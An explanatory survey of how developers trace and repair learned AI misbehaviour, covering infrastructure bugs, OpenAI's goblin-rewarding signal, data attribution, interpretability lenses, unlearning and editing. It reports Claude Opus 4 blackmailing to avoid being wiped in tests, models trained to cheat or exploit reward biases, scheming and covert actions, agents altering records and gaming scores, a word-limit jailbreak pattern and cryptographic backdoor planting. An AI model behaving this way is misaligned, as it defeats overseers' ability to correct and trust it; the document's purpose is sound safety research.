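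Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that AI models are harder to predict than ordinary programs. Ordinary programs are imperfect, he says, but their behaviour is largely predictable in normal use because programmers wrote down the rules. A model can surprise its designers on a new input even when that input closely resembles the training examples. He adds that many models answer the same question differently each time. This second point is weaker than it looks, since the variation comes mostly from a random choice among likely tokens, and developers can turn that off or fix its seed. There is good evidence for his first point. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of a fine-tuned model's eight test questions. The average harmfulness of the answers then differed by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale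 between versions of the same question.

One of Manheim's readers objected that software has always included data as well as instructions, that running a model is just running software, and that plenty of ordinary bugs arise from an unlucky combination of code and input. He thought people who call AI software have better conversations about it, because everyone knows software can break, while those who deny it drift into philosophy. Manheim answered that he was asking which category helps people think. On that level the dispute is about a word. CSET's explainer suggests a more substantive objection, that if the data, the training goal and the surrounding system cause misbehaviour, developers can trace it to one of them and correct it, and a wrong entry in the data is a bug like any other.

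Some learned misbehaviour does come from an identifiable fault in the data or the training process. CSET describes a system for reading chest X-rays that learned to predict disease from the mark identifying the hospital. Anyone who had noticed this beforehand would have removed the marks or balanced the data across hospitals. In April 2025 a change in post-training made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version and revised the training goal. The benchmarks that reward guessing are another example, since their faulty scoring rule is written down. In 2026 GPT models developed an odd tendency to mention goblins, which came from two post-training processes that reinforced each other.

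Other cases have no clear bug. Kalai and colleagues' base model makes errors even with flawless data and an objective that works as intended. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 classifiers on the same data with the same objective but different random seeds. Some did worse than others on pixelated pictures, though their seeds were no more mistaken than the rest. Calling the shortage of pixelated training pictures the bug would not help prevent such failures, because every training set lacks countless things and nobody can say beforehand which omissions will matter.

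Emergent misalignment lies in between. Insecure code is clearly bad data, and a company that filtered it out would avoid this instance of the problem. The number sequences are harder to fault. Li and colleagues also mention a dataset that produces the effect although it contains nothing worse than unpopular tastes. In one example the assistant, asked what music it likes, says it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". Software has awkward cases too, such as `memcpy`, but once the cursor flaw was public, any C programmer could read the line and see the error. Someone who knows that examples like the recorder solos can make a model misaligned can reread this one and still find nothing wrong with it. Li and colleagues' distance measure helps predict which questions will draw harmful answers after such training, but they tested it only on datasets that other researchers had already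 found to cause the effect.

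## Finding the cause of a learned behaviour

When users complain that an AI product has got worse, its developers first have to work out where the fault lies. The product consists of a model's weights and ordinary software, which sends each request to a server, adds instructions to the user's message and turns the model's probabilities into words. The software may contain a mistake. The training set-up may be at fault, for example through a badly chosen reward. Or the set-up may have worked as intended and the model learned something unwanted anyway. In all three cases, users see poor or strange answers.

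### Faults outside the weights

In August 2025 a growing number of users reported that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

| Bug | What went wrong | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers; 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went astray in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
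| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A wrong setting gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Engineers undid the change on 2 September |
| Compiler, from late August | A shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | Engineers undid the change in September, then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation |

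On Google's TPU chips, some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could differ on which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler bug in the shortcut. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and its effects depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers still reduced it to a small piece of code that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. They could then send this code to the people who maintain the compiler.

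Anthropic needed weeks to get that far. Its benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs' symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the cause harder to find but in hindsight was a strong clue. The corrupted output never appeared on the other companies' platforms that offer Claude, and on Amazon's platform misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent. If the same weights give good answers in one place and bad ones in another, the cause is probably outside the weights.

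Anthropic used a comparison of this kind in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* said that programs calling the models directly were unaffected and attributed the problems to three changes to the product. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of only once after an idle hour. And a new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100.

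The reasoning bug was an ordinary coding defect, though it got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The line in the prompt is harder to classify. Weeks of internal testing had raised no alarm, and engineers found the line only by deleting lines one at a time and rerunning a broad set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance. They could remove it as easily as a line of code, but nobody could have found the fault by reading it, because it is a sensible instruction in plain English and the harm depended on how the model's weights responded to it.

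### The goblins

OpenAI traced its best-known learned behaviour of 2026 to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. A single "goblin" in an answer did no harm, and nobody was especially worried at that stage.

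With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common. This time the team sorted the mentions by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. One of these, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. It accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The rate per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore:

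```
(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5)  ≈  26.7 ÷ 0.34  ≈  78
```

ChatGPT responses using the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The Nerdy instructions explained some of the whimsy but not its growth from one model to the next, so the team turned to the training records. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it compared answers that models had produced to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing those words.

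That didn't explain why goblins also appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but the team found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit stays in the setting where it was rewarded.

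Reusing the models' own answers as training data made the problem worse. OpenAI uses some of the answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If highly rewarded answers contain goblins, the fine-tuned model produces more goblins, and its answers can become examples in turn. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

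OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request.

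The investigators could trace the habit because a program can count the word "goblin", which let them compare its frequency across models, personalities and stages of training without asking anyone to judge the answers. They also had the rewards, the training answers and the fine-tuning data. Some users noticed the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, and an outsider could have counted them, but an outsider could not have audited the reward. Flattery and bad judgement are harder to count because no particular word marks them, so an investigator first needs a reliable way to recognise them.

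Even so, the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward to check whether it still mentioned goblins, and in almost a quarter of the audited datasets the reward did not favour them. The company writes only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from Nerdy training. I still find the explanation convincing because the 78-fold concentration, the bias in the reward and the contaminated fine-tuning data all support it.

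### Tracing behaviour to training data

If a behaviour has no telltale word, researchers need some other way of estimating how much each training example contributed to it. The direct way is to train the model again without the example and compare, at the cost of one training run per example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang proposed for this purpose in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model:

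```
influence of example i on f  =  − ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i(θ)
```

f is whatever the researchers want to explain, such as the probability of an unwanted answer, and θ is the model's weights after training. ∇ℓ_i(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss on example i with respect to each weight, and ∇f(θ) is the same list for f. The Hessian, H, is a table of how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes. The result is the rate at which f would change if example i counted for slightly more in training.

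A model with a single weight w shows how the estimate works. Suppose training fits w to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average loss, where the loss for each number y is ½(w − y)². The best value of w is the average of the numbers, 3. At that point the slope of the loss for the number 6 is −3, and H is 1. If f is simply w, its slope is 1, and the formula gives an influence of 3. Each number counts for a third of the average loss, so removing the 6 should change w by −⅓ × 3 = −1, to 2. Retraining without the 6 actually gives 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula extends a straight line from the current weight. The error is much smaller in a set of 300 numbers with the same proportions, where removing one 6 should lower w by 0.01000 and actually lowers it by 0.01003.

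The formula is much harder to apply to large models. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, therefore treats influence scores as a measure of how the trained model responds when a training sentence counts for more, rather than as a prediction of what retraining without it would do. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that each example's effect is spread so thinly over the weights that it is hard to separate from noise.

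For this reason some researchers compare the model's activations on different texts instead of slopes for every weight. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) does this for OLMo 2, whose developer publishes its training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages). The last stage of its post-training used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one marked as accepted and one as rejected, and trained the model to favour the accepted one. Afterwards, the 7-billion-weight version complied about 7 percent of the time when a dangerous request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". It refused the same request without the instruction.

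Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that the model answered differently before and after this stage. For each prompt, they fed both answers to the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations for each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. They then averaged these differences across the prompts to get a direction in activation space that represents the harmful change in behaviour. They did the same subtraction for every training pair, accepted minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the harmful one.

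Some of the matching pairs had the answers the wrong way round, with the accepted answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. These reversals were unintentional. Twenty language models had written the answers, GPT-4o had graded them against a rubric, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted one.

To check the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the last stage of training with changed data. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the total, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63 percent, to 2.9 percent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels in those pairs reduced it by 78 percent, to 1.7 percent. They estimated that the ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for having a language model judge every pair. Both alternatives also reduced harmful answers less.

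This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for the goblins, because retraining tests the cause directly. The ranking is still much less exact than the line number of a coding defect. Removing 30,000 pairs left more than a third of the harmful answers, so either the list missed some of the responsible pairs or other data also encouraged the habit. The method needs the training data, a checkpoint from before the change and the means to retrain, and for most commercial models only the developer has all three. Because every check meant repeating the whole last stage of training, Xiao and Aranguri verified the cause of only one behaviour.

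However, they found that behaviour without knowing what to look for. They compared a random sample of real users' prompts with a random sample of training pairs, and grouped those with similar patterns. One group reflected a new habit of putting titles in bold, another reflected longer replies to greetings like "Hi", and a third reflected compliance with harmful requests. An investigator still has to read the groups and recognise the one that matters. In earlier work on "persona vectors", Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had to choose a trait in advance, such as flattery or a tendency to hallucinate, and find its direction. According to Xiao and Aranguri, the position of the training data along that direction correlated strongly with how much the trait changed in fine-tuning.

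### Looking inside the model

Other researchers look for the cause in the model's activations rather than in its data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the effects of bad fine-tuning data in GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million patterns, called features, learned from text of the kind GPT-4o saw in pretraining.

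The team ran the same 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested each feature by "steering", which meant adding it to the original model's activations to see whether the answers became malicious, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations to see whether its answers became less malicious. Ten features passed both tests. To interpret them, the team read the texts that activated each one most strongly. For the most powerful feature, the "toxic persona" mentioned earlier, these were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters.

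The increase in this one feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every well-behaved one. It also gave an early warning, because the feature was already clearly more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. With more bad data, the test score rose as well. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on programming tasks and scored zero on the same test.

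Steering shows that the feature can produce and suppress the misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning acts through this feature alone. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning had been short and narrow, so the change they sought was likely to be one of the largest inside the model. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three related features were still among the 100 that had risen most. However, they don't know how well anyone could pick out the harmful features without a test for the harm.

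A method from July 2026 produces words that an investigator can read directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the last layer's activations determine the scores of all possible next tokens. The lens works out what the activations h at an earlier layer tend to contribute to those scores:

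```
J      =  average of  ∂(activations in the last layer) / ∂(activations in this layer)
words  =  softmax( U · norm( J · h ) )
```

J is a table showing how a small change in this layer alters the last layer, at the same place in the text or later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects what an activation usually leads to, not its effect in one sentence. U is the model's own table for turning the last layer's activations into token scores. "Norm" and "softmax" rescale the numbers, and the result is a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to produce.

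Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens output at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6, which shows that it was using the pattern the lens had found.

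Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. As it began answering 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens ranked words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" high in the list, even when the request offered nothing to cheat on. A comparison model had almost none of these words. In checkpoints from several stages of the cheating model's training, the words already appeared after it had trained on documents describing the cheats, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthened them, and later safety training weakened them without removing them. Programmers similarly rerun a failing test on older versions of a program to find the change that broke it, although here the search leads to a stage of training rather than a line of code.

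Training had taught the other model that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and that it should exploit them without telling the user. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for the comparison model, and the logit lens, an older technique, did not find them in the biased model.

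In both tests the researchers knew what the training had planted and counted the words that matched it. An investigator who did not know this would have to notice those words among many others. At some points in the text the list of words makes no sense to a human reader, and in roughly the first third of the layers it is mostly noise. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. On requests unrelated to programming, the cheating model showed no sign of its training.

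The most serious limitation is that much of what a model does bypasses the patterns the lens can read. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might miss a sufficiently practised misbehaviour in the same way.

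### What inspection cannot guarantee

Better tools may remove some of these limitations, but others are mathematical. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to verify exactly whether a simple kind of neural network can ever produce a given output. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. The obstacle for networks is therefore computing time. Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect analyser for programs in general, is not an obstacle for a network of fixed size, because such a network always finishes its calculation.

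The hardness is easy to see from a logic puzzle that belongs to the same family. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes all of them hold. To turn it into a network, use one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 1 means true, and add up these parts:

```
for the clause "a or b or not c":    1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))
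for each letter a:                   max(0, 2a − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2a)
```

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each clause part equals 1 if its clause holds and 0 if it fails. Each letter part equals 1 if its input is 0 or 1, and is smaller for anything in between. No part can exceed 1, so with m clauses and n letters the total reaches m + n only if the puzzle has a solution. A quick and exact method for finding the largest output of such networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

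The proof concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks may be much easier to check. Developers of language models face an earlier problem because they have no exact objective to check against. No verifier can test a network against "do not flatter the user".

Cryptography can also hide a model's behaviour from testers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor, a rule that changes the model's behaviour on chosen inputs. One version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A tester who can only try inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a reasonable time.

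In that version, someone who reads the network might still find the signature check. For certain simpler learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues planted a backdoor that even an inspector with the complete weights and training data cannot detect. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. So if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no general method of inspection can rule out a backdoor in every model. But the result concerns deliberate sabotage and does not show that accidental misbehaviour is equally well hidden. Nobody has proved the stronger version for large language models.

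*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The backdoor works only if training learns its secret rule from those examples, so a defender who has as many labelled examples and knows the training procedure can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together, and when it rested on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

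Accidental misbehaviour also enters through data and rewards, so Kaneko's argument is more relevant to it than the signature scheme is. But the argument assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour. Finding those inputs, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem, is often harder. For example, standard safety tests gave OLMo 2 dangerous requests that did not end with a word limit, and the model refused them.

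## Repairing a learned behaviour in a trained model

Developers can try to repair a learned misbehaviour before they know what caused it. Repairs range from changing only the software around the model, which leaves its weights unchanged, to training the model again.

### Instructions and filters

The easiest repair is a sentence in the system prompt, like the one OpenAI added to Codex to stop it mentioning goblins. An engineer can add or delete it in a minute, and it gives the model only a little more text to process with each request. The habit stays in the weights, though, and can reappear wherever the instruction is missing. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, or follow it with unwanted results, as when Anthropic's seemingly sensible limits on answer length in Claude Code made the tool worse.

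An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, describes instructions and filters as suppressing a behaviour without removing it.

A filter needs a reliable way to recognise a bad answer. Searching for the word "goblin" is easy, but recognising flattery takes judgement, usually by another model, which also makes mistakes. If the misbehaviour is rare, most of what the filter stops will be harmless. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad, and the filter stops 95 percent of bad answers and 1 percent of good ones. In a million answers, it stops 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 good ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the answers it stops are bad.

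### Fine-tuning and the blackmail tests

Fine-tuning, unlike an instruction or a filter, changes the model's weights. The best-documented repair of this kind began with tests that Anthropic published in 2025. In one test, the model handles email for a fictional organisation and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that management has decided to wipe it, that an employee called Kyle will do this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, and models from many other developers also misbehaved in such scenarios.

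In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first looked for the source of this conduct. A badly chosen reward could have encouraged it, as one apparently did with the goblins, but when they ran reinforcement learning on experimental models, misconduct fell slightly. They concluded that when Claude 4 could act, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction, because nearly all of its post-training in harmless behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

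The obvious repair was to train the model on scenarios like the tests. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
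|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model also discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

Every transcript behind the 15 percent figure showed the model refusing the kind of temptation it would meet in the tests, but the effect was small. To produce the better transcripts, the team added an instruction to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave important decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to reason this way without being told to. The actions in the two datasets were equally good, but the reasons given for them differed.

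In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. This is very different from the tests, where the model itself can act, yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. In the final rewrite of the advice data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and revised it. The post's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but a later passage attributes a nineteenfold reduction from 19 percent to this rewrite, which implies about 1 percent.

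Anthropic trained two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. The team's experimental models showed the same pattern. Training on near-copies of the tests did not improve results on a broader automated assessment, while training on the advice data gave the best overall score on an older version of it. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A careless programmer can also write a fix that only makes the regression test pass, but a reviewer would see this in the code.

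The team also tried to change what the model had learned about AI characters in general. They trained base models on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. None of the stories was written to resemble the tests, and many were about everyday situations such as a difficult conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because they come from the blackmail test alone and from models with much less post-training. The same information had less effect when it was presented as questions and answers than as documents. When the team continued training with reinforcement learning, the models that started out better behaved remained so.

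Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This means little for Haiku 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, but Opus 4.5 was not. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a perfect score on their current tests does not guarantee good behaviour in other situations. They also doubt that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

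Later evidence supports their caution. After the blackmail behaviour was repaired, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog tested agents in other simulated workplaces and found some that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

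### Training against covert action

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a similar attempt to reduce scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding this from the people it works for. They measured scheming by counting covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to the task. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written set of principles against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

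The tests covered many situations, so the result doesn't depend on one scenario like Kyle's. It also comes from a different company and agrees with Anthropic's finding that models learn more from principles than from examples of correct actions. But OpenAI and Apollo reported that rare, serious failures remained, and that the trained models may have done better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. The researchers also relied on the model's written reasoning to judge its behaviour, and this evidence will be lost if future models reason in a form that people cannot read.

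### Ten repairs by automated researchers

Kutasov's team tried many datasets by hand before one worked. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described giving this kind of work to AI agents. The ten failures they targeted included agreeing with a user's false belief, prompt injection, deception, hallucination and leaking private information. For each, they chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, that performed badly enough to leave room for improvement.

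Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, get its score and try again. A monitor, also Claude, rejected any method that used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

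```
closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)
```

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 against a target of 1.0 has closed 75 percent of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the percentages closed. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60 percent but its geometric mean is zero, so agents could not score well by perfecting one test alone. In a separate experiment, agents that optimised a single benchmark found repairs that did not generalise.

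For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every failure, in Petri, an audit in which another model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test. Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

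Most of these repairs reduced the misbehaviour without eliminating it. On agreement with users' false beliefs, the two complete runs that the team used for comparison closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap. All ten repaired models also became worse at following precise instructions, such as a required format, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The team tested for lost abilities, but with 200 prompts the test could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They write that it rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

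The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks because the agent was optimising for the same audit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The method works only for failures that people already know how to measure.

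### Editing single facts

Some methods try to change one fact in a model and leave everything else as it was. Many of them treat part of the model as a lookup table. A table of weights, W, receives a list of activations k that represents the subject of the fact, called its key, and returns W·k. The simplest edit that makes it return a new value v* is:

```
W_new = W + (v* − W·k) · kᵀ / (k·k)
```

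For any other key n, the output changes by (v* − W·k) multiplied by (k·n)/(k·k). If k is (1, 0) and n is (0.8, 0.6), the fact stored under n receives 80 percent of the change. If n is (0, 1), it receives none. The formula is the same whether or not the neighbouring fact ought to change.

When an edit changes a footballer's club, the model should also update the league he plays in but not his nationality. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called the further updates that an edit requires "ripple effects", and found that prominent editing methods often missed them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. On average, the methods correctly changed 62.5 percent of the related facts that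 should have changed, but got 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed the same wrong. Even the method that preserved the most disturbed 54.5 percent. The damage was greatest where many facts had similar keys, as expected from the formula. Huang and colleagues' own method, which plans the changes to a fact and its neighbours together, did better but did not solve the problem.

Model editing often fails even on the fact it targets. Earlier studies reported success rates of about 96 percent, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 38.5 percent when an edited Llama 2 model was asked ordinary questions. Most of the difference came from the earlier tests, which supplied the correct answer one token at a time, asked the model only for the next token, and stopped at the length of the correct answer. A model could pass by starting with the right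 name, even if it would have gone on to contradict itself. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to about 10 percent. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that a method limiting how much each edit changes the model largely preserved general abilities through long sequences of edits that degraded models edited by older methods.

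Better editing methods would still be of limited use against most of the misbehaviour described so far. An edit needs a subject, a relation and a new value, such as the name of someone's husband, and flattery involves no such fact to correct.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to undo the effect of chosen training examples, called the forget set. The usual methods adjust the weights to increase the loss on those examples, whereas ordinary training reduces it. Ideally, the resulting model would behave like one that had never been trained on them, a standard researchers call retrain equivalence.

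The one-weight model from the discussion of influence functions shows why this is hard. It was fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and ended at w = 3. Training without the 6 would have given 1.5. Suppose each unlearning step increases the distance between w and 6 by 10%. Over five steps, the weight moves from 3 to 2.7, 2.37, 2.01, 1.61 and 1.17. It passes 1.5 and would keep falling, since the stopping point cannot be worked out from the number 6 alone. A second model that had ended training at 3.1, perhaps because it was trained on the same numbers in a different order, would be at 1.33 after the same five steps, so the gap between the two models would have grown from 0.10 to 0.16.

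In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved that when two simple linear models are trained in stages on the same data in different orders, the gap between them grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. The two therefore cannot both end up matching a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. The team also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had each model unlearn one of the datasets. The effect on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percent depending on the order. The proof applies only to methods that use the data to be forgotten and nothing else. It does not cover methods that also use the remaining data, but these need more computation the more of that data they revisit.

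Unlearning can also leave the knowledge in place. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn, during unlearning, to suppress the target knowledge, which further fine-tuning can then bring back. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) cites evidence that quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, can also restore much of it, because unlearning changes each weight so little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 either way. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model may also infer a missing fact from others it retains. For example, a model that can no longer name someone's grandmother may still be able to name the person's mother and the mother's mother.

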